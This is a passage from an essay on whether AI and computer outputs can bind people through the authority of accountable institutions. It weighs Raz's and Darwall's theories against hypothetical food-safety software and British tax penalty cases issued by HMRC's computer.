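# Whether AI outputs can carry authority derived from accountable human institutions

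## Advice, orders and derivative authority

In law and political philosophy, authority is the standing to impose duties on other people by telling them what to do. Legislatures, courts, tax offices and employers all claim it. Until a few decades ago, people wrote or spoke nearly every instruction these bodies gave. Software now issues many of them, and artificial intelligence (AI) can compose instructions that no person has drafted or read. A machine holds no office and owns no business, so if its output binds anyone, the obvious explanation is that an institution with its own authority backs the output and is accountable for it.

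An older kind of automation raises the same issue in a simpler form. In April 2013 a computer issued a notice in the name of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, requiring a man named Peter Marano to file a tax return. He missed the deadline of 31 January 2014. HMRC charged him £100, then more, and in March 2017 added a late-filing penalty of £574,422. Both sides in the Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) agreed that a taxpayer has no duty to file a return until HMRC has given notice requiring one. So the computer-issued notice created Marano's duty to file.

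Suppose a budgeting app on the recipient's phone had displayed the message "Stop eating in restaurants until May" that same morning. The advice might have been sound, and ignoring it might have left him poorer, but he would have breached no duty to anyone. Why must he obey the notice, when a computer produced both?

Penalties explain less of the difference between advice and authoritative orders than they seem to, because a bank robber also attaches a penalty to disobedience. David Owens's *What Is the Problem with Authority?* treats the robber's order as a request backed by a threat. The threat gives the cashier a decisive reason to hand over the money, and the robber need not pretend to be entitled to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), H. L. A. Hart objected to theories that reduce legal duty to punishment because disobeying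 the law and accepting the punishment is not a legally acceptable alternative to obeying it. A taxpayer who pays a £100 penalty for filing late, for example, was still required to file on time. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, does argue that an instruction is authoritative only if some sanction backs it, but this is one of eight conditions he sets.

### Practical authority and advice

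Authority can be theoretical or practical. A theoretical authority is an expert, someone whose word is good evidence, while a practical authority can give directives that others have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes an expert's judgement as a reason to believe something and a practical authority's directive as a reason to do something. Many philosophers describe practical authority as a normative power, the ability to change people's duties by following a recognised procedure, as a legislature does when it enacts a speed limit.

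Being an authority on a subject does not give someone the authority to issue orders, or vice versa. Himma points out that an oncologist remains an authority on cancer however many of her patients ignore her, and a sergeant who orders a soldier to march needs no superior knowledge of marching. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter (2019) quotes the political philosopher David Estlund's reply to the expert: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if a budgeting app built on a million household accounts gives correct advice, that alone does not give it authority over its users' spending.

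A directive is an instruction meant to settle what its addressee must do, such as an order, a notice or a ruling. Advice gives its addressee reasons to weigh and leaves the choice to them. The two cannot be distinguished by grammar. In Himma's example, a school guidance counsellor who says "you simply must apply to university" has still only given advice. Conversely, Owens observes that employers often ask for what they could order, and some leave it usefully unclear whether they are asking or ordering.

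On Owens's account, to command someone is to communicate an intention to put them under an obligation by that very communication. Advice can therefore remain advice even when someone has a duty to follow it. A patient may have promised her insurer to do whatever her doctor recommends, but the doctor did not create that duty by declaring it and cannot turn the recommendation into an order by pointing the duty out. Likewise, a company might promise its auditor to follow the output of risk software. The promise would bind the company, but the output would still be advice.

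### Reasons that replace other reasons

People weigh ordinary reasons against one another, but a directive with authority replaces some of the considerations they would otherwise weigh. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose work is the starting point for most of this literature, called such a directive a preemptive reason. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) uses the example of a speed limit. A driver on an empty highway judges that 70 miles an hour would be safe, then passes a sign that sets the limit at 55. If the limit has authority over her, it replaces her own estimate and is not just another consideration to weigh alongside the dry road and good light.

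A directive replaces only some of a person's other reasons for acting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's instruction displaces an employee's view that another task would be more efficient. It may well not displace the fact that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral, because such matters can lie outside the manager's authority. Some philosophers doubt that any reason excludes others in this way, and hold that a directive merely outweighs competing reasons or creates a presumption against acting on them. Even on these accounts, a directive has a force that advice lacks.

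That force comes from the directive's source, regardless of the merits of its content. Marano had reason to ask whether the notice came from HMRC, but he did not have to decide whether filing a return was worth his time. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, R. B. Friedman argued that the distinction between authority and advice would collapse if people could recognise an authoritative utterance only by judging whether its content deserved acceptance. So although accuracy is nearly all that matters in advice, it cannot by itself turn an AI output into an order; the output's source matters at least as much.

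In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz describes the difficulty as how to justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is the normal justification thesis: someone normally has authority over another person if that person would comply better with the reasons she already has by accepting the directives as binding than by judging for herself. A speed limit meets this condition if drivers who defer to it comply better with their own reasons in the long run than drivers who work out a safe speed for every bend.

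That test does not mention accountability. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, replies that authoritative directives do create preemptive reasons, but only because genuine authority makes the addressee accountable for complying. He calls such reasons second-personal because they depend on someone having the standing to address a demand to another. If Darwall is right, a machine without that standing could not bind anyone on its own, however good its instructions, and an institution would have to supply the standing.

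### Messengers, delegates and rules

An output has derivative authority when it has authority only because a person or institution with its own authority backs it. Letters, deputies and traffic lights had this kind of authority long before computers, but they require very different things of the intermediary, whether a person or a thing.

A private who carries the captain's order to fall back adds nothing to it, because the captain settled the order before the private left. A messenger needs little more than fidelity, and can do the job without rank, an opinion of the order, or even an understanding of it, so a sheet of paper would serve as well. Section 120 of the German Civil Code accordingly treats couriers and apparatus alike. If "the person or facilities used for its transmission" garble a declaration, the sender may set it aside on the same terms as a declaration made by mistake. Until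 the sender does so, the garbled message counts as the sender's own.

The messenger model applies only if someone has already settled the content. A program that prints a fixed penalty for everyone on an official's list can be treated as a messenger, but one that works out for itself whom to penalise, and how heavily, has no earlier decision to deliver.

Delegation is the transfer of a power to another party, who exercises it within limits set by the granter. A shop manager draws up the week's shifts, and the staff must work them even though nobody at head office has seen the rota, because the company gave the manager the power to set shifts. The granter must have held the power and had the right to pass it on. The delegate must stay within the limits, which requires recognising them and sometimes noticing a case the granter did not foresee. Delegates also usually answer to those above them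 for how they used the power.

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anything but a person can exercise authority. Himma holds that only personal and rationally competent beings can issue authoritative instructions, though he counts courts and legislatures as collective agents that can do so. On that view, software could not issue an authoritative directive, but the agency that runs it could. The Canadian jurist Hugo Cyr makes a narrower claim in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (2019). He argues that for certain decisions, having a responsible moral agent make them matters more than getting them right. He adds that which decisions these are depends on the meaning people attach to them, rather than on their nature. The limits of delegation to machines may therefore differ from one society to the next.

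A messenger can be hard to distinguish from a delegate in practice. A British provision set out in the Court of Appeal's judgment lets a tax officer who has taken every decision behind an assessment entrust the rest of the procedure to another officer, "by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The provision uses the language of delegation, but it leaves the second officer almost nothing to decide, and it gives the power to that officer, not to the computer.

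A rule can also make an outside event binding. The legislature decided in advance that drivers must stop whenever a traffic signal shows red, so a driver must stop when the light changes even though no official has decided that this particular driver must. A referee's whistle works the same way. The referee uses judgement in blowing it, but the rules of the game require players to stop at the sound, even if the referee has blown in error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Enoch explains directives in general in a similar way, as changing the facts so that they trigger reasons people already had.

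The event that triggers the duty needs no understanding or standing, but people must be able to recognise it and it should be reliable. A conscription lottery, for example, uses numbered balls. Of the three arrangements, this one accommodates machines most easily, because a legislature can attach a duty to almost any event, including an AI output. But unless the legislature has written in an exception, the rule binds people even when the output is faulty. The people who chose the event must also supply all the justification for it. Someone who questions a traffic signal, for example, has to ask the highway authority why it put the signal at that junction and when it last tested it.

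### Whose act it is, and who answers for it

Attribution means legally treating an act or output as the act of a named person or body. In British tax law, the *Finance Act 2020* does this by letting HMRC, as a body, do by computer or otherwise anything one of its officers may do.

Commercial law has a more general version in UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national legislatures from the United Nations' trade law commission. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on it in December 2024. Unless the parties to a contract have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected. The article sensibly leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. If a dealer's pricing program offers a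 new car for one pound, the dealer made the offer, but other law determines whether the dealer must hand over the car. Attribution does not confer authority, either. The budgeting app's messages may well count in law as its maker's, but nobody has to obey the maker.

"Accountability" is ambiguous here because two parties can owe it. The subject's accountability is the duty of the person given a directive to answer for complying with it. Marano owed this duty to HMRC, and Darwall builds his theory on this kind of accountability. The institution's accountability is the duty of the body behind the directive to explain, justify and correct it, and to bear the consequences.

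Owens gives a reason to think that authority and responsibility go together. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car. By claiming the authority to command, the officer also takes responsibility for what the soldier does in obeying, so the soldier can refer anyone who complains to the officer. Owens has human superiors in mind, but his account suggests a problem for machines. If an inspector shuts a restaurant on the instruction of a program with no official behind it, he has nobody to refer the owner to.

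An institution's accountability has five parts. The addressee must be able to identify and find the body or official who answers for a directive. Marano could, since he never disputed that the notices came from HMRC. That body or official must be able to give reasons for the directive, and Cyr notes that algorithmic decisions raise problems of both evidence and intelligibility. The addressee must have a way to contest the directive, as Marano did when he appealed to a tax tribunal and made HMRC prove that its notices were valid. Whoever hears the challenge must have the power to reverse the decision, so a complaints desk that can only apologise is not enough. And a bad directive must have consequences for the body that issued it or the people who run it, such as a refund, damages, a dismissal or a lost election.

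A directive can probably replace the addressee's own deliberation when she acts and still leave the institution owing her an explanation later. Cyr asks, on a sceptic's behalf, why she should be entitled to question the grounds of a directive that is supposed to preempt her judgement. A speed limit settles how fast a driver may go when she passes the sign, but she can still ask the council next week why the limit is so low, and a court can still inspect the council's grounds.

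Institutional accountability does not by itself create authority. The company that sells the budgeting app may have a registered name, a help desk and a refund policy, and it could realistically be sued over careless recommendations, but it still has no authority to order a customer to leave a restaurant. Being answerable for an output is at most one of several conditions for that output to be binding.

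### Three questions for every case

People tend to confuse three questions about an AI output: whether the law attributes it to the institution, whether the institution had the power it used, and whether the person addressed has a moral duty to obey. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

A forged tax notice has no authority because it cannot be attributed to HMRC, even if HMRC could lawfully have issued the same notice. A genuine notice telling a taxpayer to leave her job would be attributable to HMRC but would not bind her, because the power to collect taxes does not include a power over careers. Courts enforce that limit through judicial review, examining whether a public body acted within its powers and by a lawful process. The employment contract largely sets the equivalent limits on what an employer can order an employee to do.

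Moral duty is the hardest of the three, and the difficulty predates automation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think even a legitimate and reasonably just state imposes legal obligations that some of its subjects have no moral obligation to perform. One tradition bases the duty to obey on consent. An employee consents in some form by taking the job, but hardly any citizen has consented to a state. Another tradition bases the duty on the idea that, in fairness, people who benefit from a scheme that others sustain by obeying its rules should do their share. Critics of this view reply that a taxpayer who sends the money she owes to Oxfam instead breaks the law without obviously free riding on anyone.

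If an output gets all its authority from an institution, it cannot have more authority than the institution has. For example, if a taxpayer has no moral duty to obey HMRC's officers, a notice from HMRC's computer does not give her such a duty.

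## Does authority require someone who can be held to account?

A machine needs to derive authority from an institution only if it cannot have authority of its own, and Raz's normal justification thesis seems to allow that it could. Imagine that a city's food-safety agency runs software that analyzes inspection reports, delivery records and customers' complaints, and identifies dangerous kitchens more reliably than any official. Restaurant owners already have good reason not to poison their customers. If they would act on that reason better by following the software's instructions to close than by judging for themselves, the software appears to pass Raz's test, whether or not the agency exists.

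Darwall accepts Raz's view that authorities create preemptive reasons, but objects that such an owner would have nobody to answer to. According to *Political Authority and Expertise*, they disagree about what gives anyone the capacity to create such reasons.

### An expert nobody has to obey

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, defines practical authority partly in terms of accountability. A has authority over B only if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying. He defines authority, responsibility, valid demands and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, and argues that nobody can derive a conclusion about any of the four from premises that include none of them. So facts about who knows best, or about what would have good results, cannot by themselves show that someone has authority.

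His example is a man standing on a woman's foot. She might get him to see that she is in pain, through words or just a grimace, which gives him the same reason to move that anyone able to relieve the pain would have. Or she might demand that he get off. If he accepts the demand, he accepts that she has the standing to make it and to complain if he doesn't move.

Darwall then imagines someone who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet, and lets no other consideration count against this, but denies that he answers to anyone for it. This person recognises a requirement without recognising anyone's authority. A restaurant owner could treat the software the same way. She might resolve to close whenever its output is an instruction to close, never weigh that instruction against a night's takings, and still not be accountable to the software.

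In 2010, Darwall challenged Raz with an example that McBride (2011) quotes in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Darwall supposes that he has prudential reasons to save for retirement, apart from any duty to support himself or others, and that a financial expert understands those reasons far better than he does. He would do best to follow her directives rather than treat them as advice to weigh. By Raz's test, she should therefore have authority over him. Yet she seems to have no right to his obedience, and he would not wrong her by spending the money instead.

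McBride points out that a reader can accept this case without accepting Darwall's theory. Raz himself wrote that anyone who exercises authority invokes a duty to obey, and the saver has no duty to obey the expert.

Darwall argues that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason. Star and Delmas trace the idea to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held that the benefits of holding someone responsible do not show that the person is responsible. Similarly, even if protecting a right would make society happier, it would not follow that anyone has that right. The good results of obeying the financial expert are reasons to do as she says, but not to think that she is entitled to demand it.

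The last step concerns preemption, and Darwall sums it up in a slogan: "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable". He imagines an alarm clock whose recorded voice tells the sleeper he must get up now. The sleeper may do well to treat the recording as an order, but Darwall argues that his reasons for staying in bed still count and that nobody could blame him for defying a clock. Hiring a person to say the same words at the bedside would make no difference.

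Accountability plausibly excludes the other reasons because it limits what a person can offer as an excuse. A private who skipped his push-ups cannot clear himself with the sergeant by saying he thought a rest would be more useful. The sleeper owes no one such an explanation, so his wish for another hour in bed still counts as an ordinary reason.

The examples still do not fully support the slogan. They show that treating a non-preemptive instruction as preemptive can be useful, but not that only accountability could make an instruction preemptive. For Raz, as Star and Delmas explain, a speed limit gives drivers a preemptive reason because following it serves their other reasons better. He does not infer that the reason exists from the usefulness of pretending that it does. Darwall's argument therefore depends mostly on the pension case.

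### What the expert knows and what an authority settles

Raz (2010), in *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality*, replied by agreeing that the expert has no practical authority but denying that she meets his test. She is a theoretical authority who knows more about pension funds than the saver does. Once she names a fund and he believes her because she is an expert, he knows which fund to choose as well as she does, so he has nothing further to gain by taking her word as an order.

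Traffic rules are different because neither side of the road is correct until a legislature chooses one and thereby makes it correct. Raz's own examples of instructions that create a correct answer in this way are those that coordinate people and those that make a vague boundary precise.

McBride finds two principles behind the reply. The first is that an instruction falls outside the normal justification thesis if, once it has been given, the recipient knows as much about that specific matter as the person who gave it. The second is that a person must be able to know that the supposed authority knows better. McBride does not judge whether the reply succeeds, but he notes that on these principles the thesis would need some addition to classify the financial expert even as a theoretical authority, which she plainly is.

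The reply changes what Raz's theory implies about the restaurant software. Suppose the software reports that an owner's refrigerators have been running warm and her kitchen is unsafe, and she has good grounds to trust it. She ought to close because of the state of the food, and the report is evidence of that state, like an expert witness's testimony. Greater accuracy would make the software's reports better evidence, but would not give it the authority to order her to close.

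Suppose a water shortage allows only 40 of the city's 100 restaurants to open each night, and the software draws up the rota. There was no earlier fact about which 40 should open on Tuesday, so an owner cannot learn the answer from the rota and then set it aside. Here the software might meet Raz's test, but only if the other owners follow the rota too. Star and Delmas report that this is why Raz thinks political authorities normally need actual power over people. The city would have that power, but a hobbyist who posted an equally good rota online would not. So Raz's theory, which does not mention accountability, can also require an institution behind the software, because authority in such cases depends on somebody people will actually obey.

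Under the knowability principle, owners must also be able to find out how well the software performs. If the city keeps the error rate secret and they have no other way to find out, the software's accuracy gives it no authority over them.

Raz does not think his theory competes with Darwall's. He takes Darwall to be asking who may demand that people perform duties they already have, while his own theory explains the power to impose new ones. Star and Delmas doubt that this removes the conflict, since Raz and Darwall both claim to be explaining the ordinary concept of authority.

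### Could a reliable alarm clock have authority?

Star and Delmas defend Raz differently, by questioning the intuitions behind Darwall's examples. They suggest that people hesitate to give a cookery teacher authority over an adult pupil because people seldom know what is best for another adult's life. If the teacher had complete knowledge of what was best for the pupil, and he had good grounds to believe that she did, Star and Delmas would not find it odd to call her a practical authority over him. They then invite readers who accept this to consider whether a sufficiently reliable alarm clock might have authority too. By the same reasoning, the restaurant software might have authority with no agency behind it.

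Star and Delmas anticipate the objection that the authority in such cases comes from a contract. If someone hires a life coach to get him out of bed, the coach seems to have some authority over him, but a stranger who has secretly gathered equally accurate information about him and turns up with a life-changing instruction seems to have none. Darwall could say that the client made an agreement with the coach but not with the stranger. They answer that trust explains the difference equally well, because the client has grounds to trust the coach but not the stranger.

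These explanations lead to different conclusions once the stranger has a public record. Suppose he has advised thousands of people, and published results from independent testers show that he is almost always right. His new subject has excellent grounds to trust him but has no agreement with him. Most people would probably say that he may advise her to leave her job but not order her to. If so, trust was not the whole explanation. An AI system with published test results is in much the same position.

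Star and Delmas also use "authority" in a weaker sense than an agency would want. They say the pupil really ought to follow the all-knowing teacher, whether or not anyone could appropriately blame him for refusing. An agency that orders a restaurant to close wants the owner to be held to account if she stays open, in addition to its being true that she ought to close.

### Justifying the one who commands

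In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, N. P. Adams reaches a conclusion close to Darwall's without relying on Darwall's wider moral theory. Adams argues that most of the literature focuses on when it is rational to defer and neglects what entitles anyone to demand deference. A passer-by who tells a smoker to stop may be right about the smoker's health, but the smoker can still ask what entitles the passer-by to demand it.

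Adams sets four conditions on authority:

- The subject must already have a duty weighty enough to override her right to decide for herself.
- She must be more likely to fulfil that duty by following the other person's commands than by following her own judgement.
- The person commanding must understand and accept the responsibility of command.
- That person must be trustworthy enough, given how much the subject stands to lose by deferring.

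In his example, two friends, one of them a doctor, find badly injured hikers far from help. The other friend has a duty to help, the doctor knows how, and she takes responsibility for what she tells him to do, so he must follow her instructions. If she mainly wanted to study hiking injuries, he should check everything she said against his own judgement, however skilled she was.

The duty condition is meant to answer a worry Adams mentions, that Raz's theory would subject people to the authority of reliable computers. Raz limits authority to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for oneself, but Adams thinks the limit should depend on whether a person has the right to decide, not on whether it would be better if she did. A budgeting app therefore fails the condition, because its user has no duty to stop eating in restaurants. The food-safety software meets it, because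 owners have a duty not to poison people and, by assumption, the software helps them fulfil it. But to have authority, the software would also have to accept responsibility for its commands and be committed to the right reasons, and its accuracy does not show that it meets either requirement.

An institution can meet these conditions even if no individual official does. Adams holds that an agency's competence lies partly in how it uses its experts, and that its commitment to the right reasons can consist in constitutional limits, public justifications and accountability mechanisms. A clerk's order can bind even if she lacks good character, provided the system that gave her the office is trustworthy enough.

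The condition about accepting responsibility is the most open to dispute. Accepting responsibility could be part of being a good commander without being necessary to be a commander at all, just as an unkind parent is still a parent. Adams replies that parents do lose their powers over a child if they fail badly enough in their duty of care, and that he asks only for a similar minimum. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how careless an agency can become before its orders stop being binding.

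### The derivative argument

If Darwall or Adams is right, the software needs an institution. The argument that an institution can supply what it lacks has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The institution has authority over the addressee in the matter at hand.
2. That authority includes the right to settle how the institution produces its directives.
3. The institution adopts the system's outputs, within stated limits, as its own directives.
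4. The institution answers for those directives and can revoke them.
5. Therefore, the addressee answers to the institution for complying with an output, and does not answer to the machine.

Darwall's alarm clock shows why this argument is attractive. Suppose the clock is in a barracks, and the sergeant has ordered the recruits to get up when it sounds. The recording is the same and the clock has no more standing than before, but a recruit who stays in bed now has to answer to the sergeant.

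The premise about how directives are produced is easy to overlook. An agency with the power to close restaurants may not use any method it likes to choose which ones to close. The statute may require an official to hear the owner before deciding, and some philosophers think certain decisions are no longer public decisions when a machine makes them.

The argument works differently for messengers, delegates and rules. Software is only a messenger if officials have already decided which kitchens to close and it just addresses and posts the notices. In that case the argument is sound but proves little, because the agency is adopting its own decision and its freedom over methods covers little more than how the notices are prepared and sent. That result does not extend to the software in the example, which chooses which kitchens to close.

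Delegation describes that software better but makes the argument harder to defend, because delegates normally answer to whoever appointed them. The agency can retrain software or switch it off, but if it cannot hold software responsible, the people who chose and supervise the software must bear the responsibility. Adams makes this easier to accept, because his four conditions apply to the institution that holds the authority, not necessarily to each delegate. If a clerk need not be personally trustworthy, perhaps software need not be either. But office rules restrain a clerk partly because she understands them and could lose her job. With software, the agency needs other restraints, such as tests before use, records of each decision and firm limits on what the software can order.

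The simplest version is a rule that any restaurant on the software's list must close. The agency creates the duty by announcing the rule, and a listing only triggers it, so the software needs no delegated power. Mistaken listings also bind unless the rule makes an exception for them. The agency must have the power to make such a rule, which is different from the power to close one restaurant after considering its case.

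### Can an institution command what it did not foresee?

*What Is the Problem with Authority?* quotes Raz's phrase that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". When the software orders a particular noodle bar to close, it is hard to say who that other person is. On Owens's account, a command expresses an intention to oblige someone, but nobody at the agency has heard of the noodle bar, so nobody seems to have intended to oblige its owner.

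One answer is that intentions can be general. A captain who tells her company to obey the scout's signals intends the soldiers to stop when the scout raises a hand, though she doesn't know when or where that will happen. Likewise, the agency can intend any restaurant the software lists to close.

Institutions may not need even that much from any individual. Adams considers an official who stamps an order by accident. Commands require an intention, but the accidental stamp may still exercise the office's authority, so he concludes that the intention must exist at the level of the institution and depend on its rules. If an order can bind when the official did not mean to issue it, it can presumably also bind when no official foresaw its content.

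The rules of adoption also limit which outputs count as the agency's. If the software ordered the owner of the noodle bar to dismiss her cook, the agency could fairly say that it had never adopted outputs of that kind. An order of an approved kind is a harder case if it rests on a ground that the agency would reject. Suppose the software has learned that restaurants with reviews in foreign languages attract more complaints, and closes the noodle bar for that reason. The agency adopted closure orders, so it has probably issued this one, but it cannot defend it. Lack of foresight therefore seems to threaten the adoption premise less than it threatens the premise that the institution answers for its directives.

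### Accountability in two directions

A more basic problem is that the argument's fourth and last premise concerns what the agency owes the owner, while its conclusion concerns what the owner owes the agency. Administrative law makes the agency answer to the owner for its order, but in Darwall's theory the owner answers to the agency for closing. On Darwall's definitions, the conclusion would follow from the other premises alone, so a regime that never explained itself or corrected a mistake could accept the same argument without its fourth premise.

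Darwall's claim that making a demand commits a person to a kind of equality offers a way to connect authority with accountability. He argues that when a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, she holds him responsible for complying, rather than just pointing out a reason to do them. She must therefore assume that he can recognise her authority and hold himself to the order. If he disobeys and she blames him, she implies that he could see for himself that he is to blame. So although only she can give orders, she must credit him with an authority they share as free and rational people who can hold themselves and each other to demands. Otherwise she would merely be threatening him. Darwall concludes that anyone who claims genuine authority must be able to justify it to the people subject to it, in a way consistent with their equal standing.

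This brings the theory closer to administrative law, but the two still differ. A political philosopher might be able to justify the food-safety agency's authority in a book that nobody at the agency has read. That would not oblige an official to explain Tuesday's order to the owner of the noodle bar, or mean that anyone must have the power to cancel it. Darwall's requirement also concerns the authority to give orders in general, whereas the owner is complaining about one order.

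The missing step probably depends on the fact that institutions make mistakes. An owner can reasonably accept a duty to close her restaurant when a fallible agency orders it, if she can get the agency's mistakes corrected. It is much less clear that she could reasonably accept the same duty if she had no recourse. On this reading, answering for directives is part of what gives a fallible institution its authority, and the fourth premise supports the first. Darwall's account of civil wrongs fits this reading, since he holds that people who suffer an injury have their own standing to claim compensation. A claim by the owner of a wrongly closed restaurant would make the agency answer to her, as administrative law requires.

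Even Darwall's original step from demands to equality is open to doubt. A review of his 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls the official argument for this step very difficult and asks why someone could not simply opt out of making and accepting demands. The reviewer also asks what kind of "we" can make a demand. Three people in different streets may each truly say "we are in a snowstorm" without forming a group that could demand anything. Two people playing patty-cake do form such a group, because each must understand that they are playing together. An agency might resemble the people in the snowstorm if one team bought the software, another maintained its data, a third posted the notices, and none regarded the closure orders as its own.

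Adams connects the two directions more directly. He argues that because an authority demands that people make themselves vulnerable to it, it has the power to make that demand only if it accepts responsibility for the results. A government that does not recognise its responsibilities to citizens therefore lacks political authority. Citizens might still have to follow its rules on storing industrial chemicals, but only because the rules are a good guide to safe storage. By the same reasoning, if the agency disowned its software's mistakes, its closure orders would become only expert advice. Anyone who rejects the claim that authority requires accepting responsibility will need Darwall's longer argument to connect the two directions.

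### Who vouches for the machine?

An institution needs people who can answer for an output, as well as a rule that it will. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machine "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting something as an action. Someone who asserts that a kitchen is unsafe undertakes to defend the claim and to accept what follows from it. Sparrow and Flenady say most writers on the subject have concluded that machines cannot bear responsibility for their actions. If so, machines cannot assert anything.

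Sparrow and Flenady compare an AI output to the squawk of Brandom's parrot, which has learned to produce the words "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from an instrument reading, but the parrot has not made a claim and cannot defend one. They suggest that people seldom notice the same is true of machines because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for the machine, and users are really relying on that person.

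Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion seems stronger than their example supports. If a reliable squawk is evidence of something red, a reliable alert is evidence of a dangerous kitchen, and an owner who hears it has some reason to look in her refrigerators. But she has no one to question. If she says the alert is wrong, somebody has to give grounds for it or withdraw it. An official who replies that "the machine said so" gives an excuse for believing the claim but doesn't justify it. On their account, the official is still responsible for the claim.

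A person can vouch for software without fully explaining how it works. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgement and have watched the software perform reliably over time. The wider community decides who can vouch, and it can withdraw that permission later if relying on the machine proves irresponsible. But Sparrow and Flenady warn against assigning responsibility to people who did not, or could not, stand behind an output. If the agency names a duty officer as responsible for every closure but gives her no means of checking any of them, she can be blamed for the agency's orders, but the agency has still not answered for them.

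Vouching cannot replace authority, either. An engineer at the company that sold the software may be the best person to vouch that the noodle bar's kitchen is dangerous, but she has no power to close it. The agency has that power but may have nobody who can judge whether the software is reliable. The derivative argument works only if the agency has both the power to give the order and access to someone who can defend the factual claim behind it.

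### Whether to keep the human reviewers

Suppose the software issues 1,000 closure orders in a year and gets 20 wrong, closing kitchens that were safe. The agency has officials review every order. They correct 15 of the 20 mistakes, but also cancel 30 of the 980 sound orders, which leaves 30 dangerous kitchens open. There are now 35 errors instead of 20. The last column of the table shows what happens if officials review an order only when the owner appeals. Here, all 20 owners whose safe kitchens were closed appeal, along with 98 of the others, and the reviewers are exactly as accurate as before.

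| | No review | Every order reviewed | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe kitchens closed | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Dangerous kitchens left open | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Total errors | 20 | 35 | 8 |

Raz's thesis compares following the agency's directives with judging for oneself, so the totals alone do not settle whether the agency should use reviewers. If owners left to themselves would get 200 of these cases wrong, the agency would pass the test with or without the reviewers. But for Raz, the point of authority is to help people comply with the reasons they have, which favors whichever arrangement does that best. If all errors are equally bad, he should prefer no review to reviewing everything.

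The errors may not be equally bad. Reviewing everything spares 15 safe restaurants but leaves 30 dangerous ones open, so it is better if wrongly closing a safe restaurant is more than twice as bad as leaving a dangerous one open. That seems unlikely when the danger is food poisoning, but it might be true when the hygiene failings are mild and closure would bankrupt the owner. Raz also has a reason to keep some checking, however the errors are weighed. Owners must be able to know that the system does better than they would, and they can't know this unless somebody measures its errors. An audit could do this without any power to cancel orders.

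For Darwall, the totals cannot show that the agency is entitled to demand closure, because good results are the wrong kind of reason for that. But he allows that consequences can figure within second-personal reasons, and the people who eat in the 30 dangerous restaurants have their own standing to demand that nobody poison them. The case for review comes from his requirement that the agency be able to justify its authority to each owner as an equal, not from his definition of authority, which concerns only what the owners owe the agency. Telling one of the 20 owners with mistaken orders that the other 980 orders were correct does not answer her objection. She needs someone who will hear it and can act on it. The 980 owners with dangerous kitchens need the same opportunity, but an official does not need to re-examine the orders that owners do not want to contest.

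Both views therefore favour review on appeal in this example. It leaves fewer errors than the software alone as long as fewer than half of the owners whose closures were justified appeal. At half, the 15 wrongful cancellations would offset the 15 corrections. It is optimistic to assume that every owner whose closure was wrong appeals, since some will lack the time or money. Reviewers may also make more mistakes when they hear only from people who want to reopen.

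Raz's and Darwall's views have different implications if appeals do more harm than good. Suppose the software improves until it makes one mistake in 1,000 orders, while the reviewers stay the same and the same 98 owners whose kitchens were rightly closed appeal. The reviewers would cancel three correct orders for each mistake they had a chance to correct. On Raz's view, the agency should probably stop letting reviewers cancel orders and keep only the audit. On Darwall's view, the one owner with a safe kitchen could still demand a hearing, and the agency would have to find better reviewers.

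## British tax penalties issued by computer

From 2017 to 2024, British judges worked out how a penalty notice from HMRC's computer must be connected to someone with the power to penalise. At first they required an officer to have decided on the penalty personally. By 2024, under a new statute, HMRC had to show only that the notice came from HMRC.

### A penalty that no officer decided

HMRC charged Khan Properties Ltd £100 because its company tax return, due by 31 March 2017, arrived on 16 May. Taxation's *Computer is not a person* (2017) reports that the penalty notice used the words "I attach" but named no person, giving the sender only as "HMRC CT Services Corporation Tax Services HMRC UK".

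HMRC had used section 100 of the Taxes Management Act 1970, which lets an authorised officer set a penalty at the amount that is "in his opinion" correct or appropriate. The First-tier Tribunal, where tax appeals begin, took those words literally. According to Ross Martin's *Computer not permitted to issue penalties*, the judge, Richard Thomas, held that a flesh and blood officer must decide to impose the penalty, but may then leave a computer to carry out the instruction. The notice should also name the officer, so that the taxpayer knows where to send an appeal. HMRC's own manual extract, which it gave the tribunal, showed that its system issued these penalties automatically.

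So the computer could deliver the decision but could not make it. It could work out that a return was more than six weeks late, but it could not judge whether £100 was the right amount. However, Thomas confined the ruling to this kind of penalty, and the company had a second ground for winning: its accountant was late because HMRC had suddenly withdrawn its own filing software.

Other judges had similar doubts. According to Mazars' *Company tax return late filing penalty must be issued by an individual* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted in the 2016 case of *Donaldson* that HMRC could adopt a general policy of penalising everyone whose return was more than three months late. The court doubted that a computer programmed with that policy could give valid notice of the penalty, but it did not have to decide the point. RPC's *Expion* quotes a letter HMRC sent to a firm called Expion Silverstone,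 which had asked who decided on its penalties. HMRC replied that it could not name anyone because its computer systems had issued them automatically. The firm knew which body had penalised it and could appeal, but HMRC could not tell it whose judgement it was appealing against.

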